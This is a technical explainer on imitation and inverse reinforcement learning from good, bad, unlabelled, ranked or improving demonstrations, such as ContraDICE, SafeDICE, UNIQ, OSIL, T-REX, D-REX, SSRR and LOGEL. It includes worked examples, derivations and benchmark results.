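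### Scoring every unlabelled step

A few labelled trips cover too few situations to train a driver. The unlabelled trips cover many more, so Hoang and colleagues rewrite the objective in terms of $d^U$, the occupancy measure of the good and unlabelled recordings taken together:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^U)-\mathbb{E}_{d}[\Psi(s,a)],\qquad \Psi=\ell_G-\alpha\,\ell_B,$$

where $\ell_G=\log(d^G/d^U)$ and $\ell_B=\log(d^B/d^U)$ are the log ratios of good and bad occupancy to that of the combined set.

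Expanding this expression cancels $d^U$, so in theory the quality of the unlabelled data does not affect the answer, but the data helps in practice. One classifier learns to separate good steps from the combined set, another learns to separate bad steps from the same set, and their log-odds give $\Psi$ for every recorded step.

Suppose the combined set is one fifth good driving and four fifths bad, so its shares of routes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. With $\alpha=0.5$, the factor $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$ is 0.72 for route 1, 1 for route 2 and 3.33 for route 3. We get the learner's shares by multiplying each share by its factor and rescaling so that they sum to 1. An unlabelled trip on route 3 therefore counts 4.6 times as much as one on route 1.

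At $\alpha=1$ the divergence from $d^U$ disappears and $\Psi$ becomes $\log(d^G/d^B)$. The objective is then only the average of $\Psi$, so maximising it is ordinary reinforcement learning with the log ratio of good to bad occupancy as the reward.

This reward is a useful training signal because, whenever the two groups behave differently, its average is higher for the good demonstrators than for the bad. The good demonstrators' average is $\mathrm{KL}(d^G\,\|\,d^B)$, which is then positive, and the bad demonstrators' is $-\mathrm{KL}(d^B\,\|\,d^G)$, which is negative.

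But the log ratio is not the reward the good demonstrators were pursuing. At the earlier fork, where the rewards are 0 for the slip road, 2 for the motorway and 1 for the town street, good drivers take the slip road 73% of the time and base drivers 50%. The slip road and the motorway then each make up 42% of the good drivers' steps and 33% of the base drivers', so both have a log ratio of 0.24. The street makes up 16% and 33%, for a log ratio of −0.76. The motorway trip still scores higher than the street trip, by 1.24 instead of the true 1, but the individual rewards are wrong, and the motorway gets the same reward as the slip road.

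The error arises because occupancy also reflects which states a driver reaches. If the praised trips happen to start in the suburbs and the others in the city centre, $\Psi$ will also reward being in the suburbs. The dependence on states is even stronger in ContraDICE's published pseudocode, where the classifiers take only the next state as input and so score where an action leads rather than the action itself.

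### From scores to a policy

A real driver can't choose an occupancy measure freely, because nobody gets onto the motorway without using a slip road. Hoang and colleagues enforce such constraints with Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices for breaking them. There is one multiplier for each state and action, and it plays the role of $Q(s,a)$, the value of an action including what follows. Each recorded step then contributes to the loss the term

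$$(1-\alpha)\exp\left(\frac{\Psi(s,a)-\hat r}{1-\alpha}\right),\qquad \hat r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward that the current $Q$ and $V$ imply for the step.

The exponential makes training unstable. With $\alpha=0.6$, a step where $\Psi$ exceeds $\hat r$ by 4 contributes a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The researchers therefore replace the exponential with a straight line that never lies above it. The inequality $e^x\ge 1+x$ gives

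$$(1-\alpha)\exp\left(\frac{\Psi-\hat r}{1-\alpha}\right)\;\ge\; w\,(1-\alpha-\hat r),\qquad w=e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A straight line has no minimum, so raising $Q$ would lower the loss forever. To prevent this, the algorithm adds $\frac12\hat r^2$. With $V$ held fixed, each step now contributes $-w\hat r+\frac12\hat r^2$ plus terms that do not involve $Q$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat r=w$, and so, averaging over possible next states,

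$$Q(s,a)=w(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

In effect, the algorithm learns values for a known reward, $w$. In the three-route example, the rewards are 0.72, 1 and 3.33. Because $w$ is always positive, longer trips tend to score higher, which suits a walking robot better than a driver who wants to get home.

This also makes the straight line a poor approximation at the solution, where $\hat r=w$, because the line touches the exponential only at $\hat r=0$. For route 3, the exact factor $e^{-\hat r/(1-\alpha)}$ is about 0.001, but the line gives −5.7. The experiments are therefore evidence for the simplified method, not for the original objective. When Hoang and colleagues kept the exponential and capped its input, training no longer broke down numerically, but performance dropped and the method failed to learn on some tasks.

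The algorithm alternates between updating $Q$ and updating $V$. As at the fork, the value of a state is a soft average over the recorded actions, $V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a}[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}]$. To avoid computing this average over a continuous range of actions, the algorithm trains a network for $V$ by minimising the average of $e^{t}-t-1$, where $t=(Q-V)/\beta$. The minimum occurs when $e^t$ averages 1, which is equivalent to the formula for $V(s)$.

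The last step produces the policy by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. Here each recorded action is weighted in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, so the network mostly copies the valuable ones. This is safer offline than picking the action with the highest $Q$, which might be an untried action with an unreliable value estimate. Earlier methods used the weight $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. Since $V$ is the same for every action in a state, leaving it out does not change the ideal policy, and Hoang and colleagues found training steadier without it.

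### How much do the bad recordings help?

The main tests used 18 datasets, two for each of nine tasks. Four tasks involved simulated walking or running robots, four involved a robot hand and one was a kitchen task. The good set was always a single expert trajectory. The bad set had 10 trajectories for the walking and running robots and 25 for the other tasks. The unlabelled set combined a whole dataset of lower quality with expert trajectories: 30 for the walking and running robots, 100 for the hand and one for the kitchen. A score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 100 matches an expert.

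| Method | Labelled data used | Uses unlabelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | Yes | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with $\alpha=0$ | Good | Yes | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | Good | Yes | 56.6 |
| ILID | Good | Yes | 32.4 |
| Plain cloning | None | Yes | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good | Yes | 21.2 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | Yes | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | Good and bad | Yes | 9.2 |
| Plain cloning | Good | No | 2.9 |

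ContraDICE scored highest on 17 of the 18 datasets. The most informative comparison is with $\alpha=0$, which removes the bad data and changes nothing else. Including the bad data raised the score by 15 points on average. The gain was largest on a task where the hand moves a ball to a target, where the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. On several other tasks, the version without bad data was already close to the expert. DWBC-GB, the researchers' own adaptation of an older method, learned almost nothing on most tasks despite having the same three sets of recordings, so having bad data is not enough.

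The bad trajectories in these tests came from the same lower-quality dataset that supplied most of the unlabelled set, and some of them were only mediocre attempts. The labels mainly helped the method find a few expert trajectories among many worse ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that users could even draw trajectories at random from the unlabelled set and label them bad. That is an easy way to get labels when expert trajectories are rare, but it wouldn't teach a car to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre that hardly ever appears in the recordings.

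Bad recordings can partly replace good ones. With one good trajectory, ContraDICE needed only ten bad ones to reach its best performance, and even a single bad one gave good results. Without any bad data, it needed three to five good trajectories. The researchers estimate from this that two to five bad trajectories are worth about one good one on these tasks. When good trajectories were plentiful, ILID could beat the $\alpha=0$ version of ContraDICE on the walking and running robots, probably because ILID discards poor steps while ContraDICE still gives some of them weight.

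The settings are a bigger concern. Hoang and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the dataset, and report that a broad range below 1 works. A modified version that allowed $\alpha\ge 1$ generally did poorly. Their results suggest that $\beta$ needs careful tuning, although they describe it as needing little. On one dataset, the running robot HalfCheetah scored 2.2 with $\beta=10$ and 83.2 with $\beta=15$. Hopper scored 20.4 with $\beta=15$ and 94.4 with $\beta=30$. Someone who has only recordings can't run the robot to find out which value works.

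### Learning without any good recordings

Companies often collect bad recordings automatically, such as footage from crashed cars or chatbot answers that users reported, but have no labelled good ones. The bad recordings show only what to avoid, so the intended goal has to be inferred from unlabelled data. Methods for doing this differ mostly in what they assume about those data.

In 2023, Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, assumed that the unlabelled set is a mixture of two behaviours, safe and unsafe, and that the labelled recordings show the same unsafe behaviour. They considered simply maximising the divergence from the unsafe behaviour, but it has no upper limit, so training can run off towards anything that unsafe drivers never do. Instead they subtract the unsafe part. If $\rho$ is its share of the mixture, the safe drivers' occupancy measure is

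$$d^G=\frac{d^U-\rho\,d^B}{1-\rho},$$

and the learner imitates that. Nobody knows $\rho$, so SafeDICE uses the smallest value of $d^U/d^B$ over all states and actions, which is the most one can subtract without making any share negative.

The choice works when unsafe drivers do something that safe drivers almost never do. For example, if only unsafe drivers run red lights, we can estimate how much unsafe driving the unlabelled set contains from the number of red lights run in it. The choice works badly when the two groups differ only in degree. In the three-route example, the true $\rho$ is 0.8, but the rule gives $0.58/0.6\approx 0.97$. Subtracting that much leaves route shares of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the good drivers' real shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

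Half of the probability is on the wrong route, which exceeds the published error bound. That bound is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.45 here, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest ratio of safe to unsafe occupancy. The proof contains a sign error in a denominator, and correcting it gives a bound of $\varepsilon$, or 0.83. Both bounds approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so the rule is still sound for behaviour like running red lights.

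Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks with safety limits. It violated the limits less than four other methods did and kept a high return on the three tasks from one benchmark. On a button-pressing task from the other benchmark, it had a low return, as did the safe demonstrators. Its lead over the other methods widened as the number of labelled unsafe trajectories fell from 50 to 5.

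Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, object that what remains after the subtraction may not be worth imitating. They go back to maximising a distance from the bad behaviour, but keep it under control by penalising large rewards. UNIQ looks for a reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that together minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^B}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\psi$ is the penalty. In GAIL the reward and the policy work against each other, but here they cooperate: the reward marks down whatever bad drivers do, and the policy moves away from it. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, describe the same cooperative approach. One drawback is that the objective is neither convex nor concave in $Q$, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best.

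UNIQ uses the unlabelled recordings to estimate the average over bad behaviour more accurately, by weighting each step with the estimated ratio $d^B/d^U$. In theory, this makes the result independent of the quality of the unlabelled data. But the final policy is learned by weighted cloning of the same data, so it can't perform a good manoeuvre missing from them.

The comparison with SafeDICE below uses the easiest mixture of safe and unsafe data. In these simulations, a robot called Point or Car reaches goals or presses buttons and incurs a cost when it touches hazards.

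| Task | SafeDICE: return | SafeDICE: cost | UNIQ: return | UNIQ: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 26.6 | 36.3 | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| Car, goals | 29.8 | 36.4 | 21.0 | 15.4 |
| Point, buttons | 23.0 | 66.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Car, buttons | 11.8 | 116.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost in all 12 settings tested, but it lost most of the return on the button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that once the robot avoids what the unsafe demonstrators did, it has no high-return options left. This resembles the earlier example of the car that avoids crashes by staying in the garage. In another test, UNIQ had a lower cost than a policy cloned from safe demonstrations alone, which shows that it can move further from the bad behaviour than safe demonstrators do. UNIQ also treats every action in a bad trajectory as bad, although Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that some may be good.

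In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) learn the task and the safety rule from different data. They assume that every unlabelled trip achieves a high return, but that some are very safe and others very dangerous. Imitating these trips teaches the task. OSIL learns what is unsafe by fitting a cost for each state and action with the Bradley-Terry model, treating every labelled bad trip as more costly than every unlabelled one. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the unlabelled set also contains dangerous trips, but its trips are safer on average. An extra loss trains the cost model to represent neighbouring steps of a trip similarly, and removing it led to higher costs.

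OSIL then estimates $Q_c(s,a)$, the total cost to expect after an action, and trains the policy to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[\log\pi(a|s)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))].$$

The first term is plain cloning, and the second penalises expected cost from the starting state $s_0$. The weight $\lambda$ increases when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. Unlike UNIQ's policy, this one is pulled back towards the task when avoiding danger would mean doing nothing.

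On six tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a method given the true rewards and costs, and nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competitor by the researchers' measure. SafeDICE mostly did no better than plain cloning, as expected, because it assumes two behaviours and the unlabelled trajectories had many levels of cost. OSIL became less safe as the number of bad trajectories fell from 50 to 5. Burnwal and colleagues also report that the learned cost recovered the true cost function in most tasks, which makes it the closest thing in this group to a reusable reward, although it covers only safety.

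*SafeMIL*, a related method by the same team (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran), addresses the faulty comparisons by comparing groups of trips instead of single ones. If a share $q$ of the unlabelled trips is safe, a random group of $K$ contains at least one safe trip with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. With $q=0.2$, a group of ten contains a safe trip 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single trip. If all unsafe trips have about the same cost, a group containing a safe trip has a lower average cost than a group of ten bad trips, so the comparison is correct. With 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories, SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competitor's.

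All of this depends on the drivers in the unlabelled trips being good at the task, which Burnwal and colleagues name as OSIL's key limitation. If those drivers were careless and also often got lost, OSIL would learn to drive safely but still get lost. *DexDICE* (2026) avoids relying on unlabelled data for the goal by using one set of demonstrations from experts in safety and another from experts in performance, but that requires good recordings again.

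## What if behaviour is only ranked, or seen to improve?

OSIL and CCHAL both fit their scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which describes a person choosing between two particular trips. Nobody had compared any two of their trips, so both methods treat every trip in one pile as better than every trip in the other. What does the model learn from two piles instead of individual choices?

### Pairs from two piles lead back to the log ratio

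Draw one trip at random from the good pile and one from the bad pile, call them $a$ and $b$ in random order, and train a reward $r$ to tell which is the good one. The model's probability that it is $a$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, as in DPO. The true probability follows from Bayes' rule. Either $a$ came from the good pile and $b$ from the bad one, or the other way round, so

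$$P(a\text{ is good})=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(a)\,p_{\text{bad}}(b)}{p_{\text{good}}(a)\,p_{\text{bad}}(b)+p_{\text{good}}(b)\,p_{\text{bad}}(a)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(a)}{p_{\text{bad}}(a)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(b)}{p_{\text{bad}}(b)}\Big).$$

The logarithmic loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true one for every pair. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, $r(a)-r(b)$ must then equal the difference between the two log ratios. Holding $b$ fixed and varying $a$ gives

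$$r(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

In the first three-route example, consider a pair made up of routes 1 and 3. The probability that route 3 came from the good drivers and route 1 from the bad drivers is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. The ideal reward therefore gives route 3 a probability of 0.21/0.26, or 81%, of being the good drivers' trip. The log ratios of 1.10 and −0.34 give the same result. Unlike a classifier of single trips, a classifier of pairs needs no correction when the piles differ in size, because every pair contains one trip from each.

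Pairing up the piles adds no information, so the earlier warnings about log ratios still apply.

A human judge who compares individual trips adds information, because they can mark down a good driver's one bad trip or compare two trips by the same driver. If careful drivers happen to own grey cars, the log ratio rewards grey paint, but a sensible judge would ignore it. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the ideal reward is the return, up to scale and a constant.

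But judgements take time and are often wrong. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* describes a test in which online workers compared videos of Atari games, with six judgements for each pair. Twelve recordings make 66 pairs, so comparing them all takes 396 judgements per game. The researchers took the most common answer for each pair and threw out ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. Even so, only 63% to 88% of the remaining pairs were in the right order.

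### Ranking recordings, with or without a judge

The method in that test, T-REX, needs a set of recordings ranked from worst to best, none of which has to be good. It uses only the states, so a video will do without any record of the controls. It fits a reward for each state by minimising

$$-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j}r(s)-\sum_{s\in\tau_i}r(s)\Big),$$

where $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. A new agent then practises in the environment with this reward.

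A dozen recordings are very little data for a neural network, so T-REX cuts them into short clips and trains on thousands of pairs of clips. Each clip inherits the rank of its recording, which makes some labels wrong, because a low-ranked recording can contain stretches of good behaviour. For most of the Atari games, the clip from the better recording also had to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on, which is an extra assumption about the task.

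A reward learned from poor behaviour can lead to good behaviour if it extends the trend in a ranking. Suppose three drivers tailgate for 5, 3 and 1 minutes, and a judge ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward that falls with every minute of tailgating fits the ranking, and it is highest for a driver who never tailgates. Imitating the best of the three would still mean tailgating for a minute. But extending the trend can also go wrong. Suppose the drivers instead average 20, 30 and 40 km/h where the limit is 50, and the judge prefers the faster ones. The ranking doesn't show where the trend should stop, so a reward that rises with speed fits it just as well, even though that reward would favour driving at 120.

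Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, rank behaviour without a judge. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's policy from unranked recordings, then runs the clone in the environment while replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of its actions with random ones. D-REX assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse, so it ranks the resulting trips by noise level and uses them as input to T-REX. For the robots, they generated five trips at each of 20 noise levels, which gave 100 ranked trips from a single demonstration. The demonstrations only have to be better than random behaviour.

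D-REX gives a high reward to things that become rarer as noise increases, and none to things that are equally common at every noise level. This works well for haphazard mistakes but badly for habits. For example, suppose careless drivers go through amber lights 80% of the time. At a light where the only choices are driving on and braking, replacing half of the clone's actions with random ones lowers this to 65%, and replacing all of them lowers it to 50%. Driving through amber is then most common in the trips with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest, so D-REX would reward it.

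### When does the new agent beat its demonstrator?

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which the new agent is certain to do better. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $e$ be the largest error of this reward in any state. Let $\varepsilon_\Phi$ be the largest difference, over all features, between the new policy's expected discounted total and the optimal policy's. The new policy beats the demonstrations if

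$$J(\pi^*)-J(\text{demonstrations})>\varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the expected return under the true reward and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Under the learned reward, the new policy can be worse than the optimal one by at most $\varepsilon_\Phi$. The errors in the reward can mislead by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ for each of the two policies. The right side is therefore the most by which the new policy can fall short of the optimum, and a demonstrator who falls short by more must be worse.

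For example, if $\gamma=0.99$, the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.01 and $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is zero, the right side is 2. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest conceivable return is 100, and the demonstrator only has to fall short of the optimal return by a little more than 2. The condition is easiest to meet with a poor demonstrator, but nobody can check it without knowing the true reward.

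Rankings reduce the error $e$ because they can also cover roads that an expert avoids. If a trip on a slow road ranks above a trip that ends in a river, for example, the reward can't score the two roads equally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) used four ranked groups of behaviour to recover a preference for even-numbered rows over odd ones on a grid, which the best policy did not reveal. They also used GPS data to rank 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou by the share of the day each spent without a passenger. Such a ranking takes no extra work, but it measures only one part of good driving.

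Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison halves the volume of possible reward weights, so seven are enough to remove 99% of it. Very different rewards can still remain, because with 1,000 weights, a ball with 1% of the volume has 99.5% of the radius. The calculation also assumes random comparisons, and real ones are far from random.

The table shows the results on Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and T-REX received their true ranking. The two methods had different demonstrations, so their scores are comparable only alongside the best demonstration each method received.

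| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: new agent | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

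The new agents beat the best demonstration in most games, often by a wide margin. These results come from the best of three training runs, though, and choosing the best run requires the true score. The enormous Q*bert scores are also poor evidence for the learned rewards, because T-REX's reward for that game predicted true scores badly and its agent had found a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, T-REX's reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Without Q*bert, D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration was 39%, which includes a 226% gain on Beam Rider and a large loss on Pong.

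T-REX tolerated some mistakes in the ranking, up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order on Hopper. Using the online workers' judgements, it still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight Atari games, compared with seven when the ranking was correct. Given recordings of human novices and their true ranking, it beat the best human in three of five games.

On the simulated robots, T-REX's agents travelled further than the best demonstration in every test on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and in one of the two tests on the four-legged Ant. D-REX improved on the best demonstration by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah, but the HalfCheetah demonstration was very weak. On Hopper, GAIL did better than D-REX, even though GAIL is designed only to match the demonstrator.

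### From the order to the distances

A ranking does not indicate how much better one trip is than another. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX fills this gap arbitrarily. Take three trips with increasing noise and returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the part of the loss that involves the middle trip is

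$$-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\log\sigma(r_2-r_3).$$

This is convex and symmetric about the midpoint of $r_1$ and $r_3$, so the best $r_2$ is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% would then produce the same spacing of returns as 0%, 50% and 100%. But the proof assumes that each return can be set independently. A trip with 1% noise looks almost the same as one with none, and a network that scores states has to give them similar returns, so the flaw is probably smaller in practice than in the theorem.

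Chen and colleagues measured how performance really declines with noise in ten simulated tasks. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters fitted almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. The steepness and position of the curve differed from task to task. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates the curve without seeing the true reward:

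1. Run AIRL on the suboptimal demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy.
2. Add various amounts of noise to the policy, and score the resulting trips with the rough reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these scores as a function of the noise level.
4. Train a new reward so that each trip's return matches the curve's value at its noise level.

The rough reward is unreliable on noisy trips because AIRL was not trained on any. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise to the learner during AIRL training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. The next table separates the effects of the two changes, giving the correlation between learned and true returns for trips from either a cloned policy, as in D-REX, or Noisy-AIRL.

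| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better trips, since both methods failed with the cloned policy. On Ant, the improvement required both changes. New agents trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average return, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For each method, the researchers trained agents on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that requires knowing the true reward.

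They also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre human demonstrations. Its returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and the ball's downward acceleration, which combines gravity and spin, was 14% higher. These figures cover only successful strokes, which were 75% of the total, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL. But SSRR still takes the demonstrator's policy as the best point on the curve, so it should reward consistent bad habits for the same reason D-REX does.

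A judge can supply the distances instead. Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, ask for an overall distribution, such as a driving instructor's estimate that a pupil drives well for a fifth of the time, adequately for half and badly for the rest. They then look for a reward whose values over the recordings have this distribution. Many rewards can fit the same distribution. If the pupil spends equal time on two roads, for example, swapping the roads' rewards leaves the distribution unchanged. The method therefore also needs someone to rank a few trips or state their returns.

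### Watching someone learn

When people practise, their later attempts are usually better, so the order of the attempts can serve as a ranking. The T-REX researchers tested this by sorting their robot demonstrations by when the agent produced them during training. Most results were about as good as with the true ranking. Sorting by time works less well when someone improves in one way and gets worse in another. If a new driver learns to park while gradually starting to speed, the ranking favours both the better parking and the speeding.

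Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, get more from the sequence by assuming a particular way of learning. Suppose the learner follows a policy $\pi_1$ and knows the value $Q_1(s,a)$ of taking each action once and then carrying on with $\pi_1$. This value includes a bonus for unpredictability, with weight $\alpha$:

$$Q_1(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_1(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_1(a'|s')\big],$$

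where $\pi_1$ chooses the next action $a'$. In a soft policy improvement, the learner switches to a policy $\pi_2$ that chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q_1(s,a)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives $Q_1(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_2(a|s)-f(s)$, where $f(s)$ comes from the normalising constant. Putting this into both sides of the equation for $Q_1$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]=\alpha\log\pi_2(a|s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big].$$

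The left side is the true reward after potential-based shaping, with $-f$ as the potential. The right side contains only the two policies, the transitions, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. A wrong $\alpha$ only rescales it. Observing one improvement is therefore enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policy as the true one, even if neither observed policy is good.

For example, suppose a learner can take a slip road or a town street. The slip road gives a reward of 0 and leads to a choice between a motorway that gives 2 and a service road that gives 0. The town street gives 1. All three routes then end. Let $\alpha=\gamma=1$, and let the learner start by choosing at random. After one soft improvement, it takes the slip road 67% of the time and, from there, the motorway 88% of the time. The table compares three ways to score the trips.

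| Trip | True return | Recovered return | Logarithm of second policy | Log ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip road, motorway | 2 | −0.10 | −0.53 | 0.85 |
| Town street | 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.41 |
| Slip road, service road | 0 | −2.10 | −2.53 | −1.15 |

The recovered returns are all 2.10 too low, so the differences between them are correct. Treating the second policy as a maximum-entropy expert makes the motorway trip look only 0.57 better than the street, and the simple log ratio makes it look 1.26 better. Both methods ignore how the learner got from one policy to the other. When the learner valued the slip road, it still expected to take the service road half the time, and the divergence term corrects for this.

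In practice the observer sees only the learner's trips, so Jacq and colleagues use them to clone its policy at each stage. They then look for one reward that explains every change in the policy, with a separate shaping term for each change. They tested this on a small grid with 1,000 recorded steps per stage, using some learners that improved in the way the method assumes and some that didn't. The highest possible score was 5.68.

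| How the learner improved | Stages observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did well even when the learner's improvements were random in size, but it failed to beat the Q-learner. The tests on simulated robots were scored so that the learner's first observed policy was 0 and its last was 1. The observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, though the researchers had stopped the learner early, which left plenty of room for improvement. On Hopper, the observer scored −0.99. The researchers suspect that the learner fell over so often at first that the method treated lying on the ground as a goal.

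### Reading the reward from gradient steps

Many learning programs don't jump to a new policy but adjust its parameters slightly in the direction that raises the return fastest. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use this direction to infer the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights $\omega$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the policy's parameters at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the step size, and $M_t$ a table of how much each parameter affects each feature's expected total. A gradient learner moves by $\Delta_t=\alpha_tM_t\omega$, so the observer looks for the weights that minimise

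$$\sum_t\|\Delta_t-\alpha_tM_t\omega\|^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares, with the solution

$$\hat\omega=\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t^2M_t^{\top}M_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\alpha_tM_t^{\top}\Delta_t.$$

Suppose a driver's policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 4 minutes of motorway driving and 1 minute of tailgating, and raising the second by one unit adds 1 minute of motorway driving and 2 minutes of tailgating. With a step size of 0.1, the driver changes the parameters by 0.2 and −0.3. The weights must satisfy $4\omega_1+\omega_2=2$ and $\omega_1+2\omega_2=-3$, which gives 1 for motorway minutes and −2 for tailgating minutes. A single step is enough because there are as many independent parameters as features. A driver who is already optimal doesn't change the parameters, so this method can't infer the weights from the optimal behaviour that classical inverse reinforcement learning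 requires.

When the observer has only trips, Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm, LOGEL, clones the policy at each stage, estimates $M_t$ from the trips, and then alternates between solving for the step sizes and for the weights. Observing more steps reduces the error, but in theory part of it can be removed only by estimating $M_t$ more accurately. That part made no visible difference in the experiments.

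On a grid with five kinds of terrain, LOGEL recovered the weights from all four learners it observed, including three that did not use gradient steps. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others. LOGEL also found a useful reward on Hopper, where the older method again failed. But LOGEL had an advantage there, because it only had to weigh the distance moved and the size of the action, while the older method had to learn its reward with a neural network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also studies a gradient learner, but assumes a small step size that the observer knows.

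### What if the way of learning is unknown?

An observer doesn't know what algorithm a human learner uses, and people sometimes get worse before they get better. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can still infer under weaker assumptions. They start with a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by predicting that the learner will repeat its last choice. In a task with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

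Nothing more is certain. Suppose a driver takes the motorway every day from the first. This driver has no regret whether the motorway is far better than the town street or the two are equally good. The recordings are identical in both cases, so any method of prediction will have an error that never shrinks in at least one of them. Slower learners' mistakes can reveal more, but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee that they make any informative ones.

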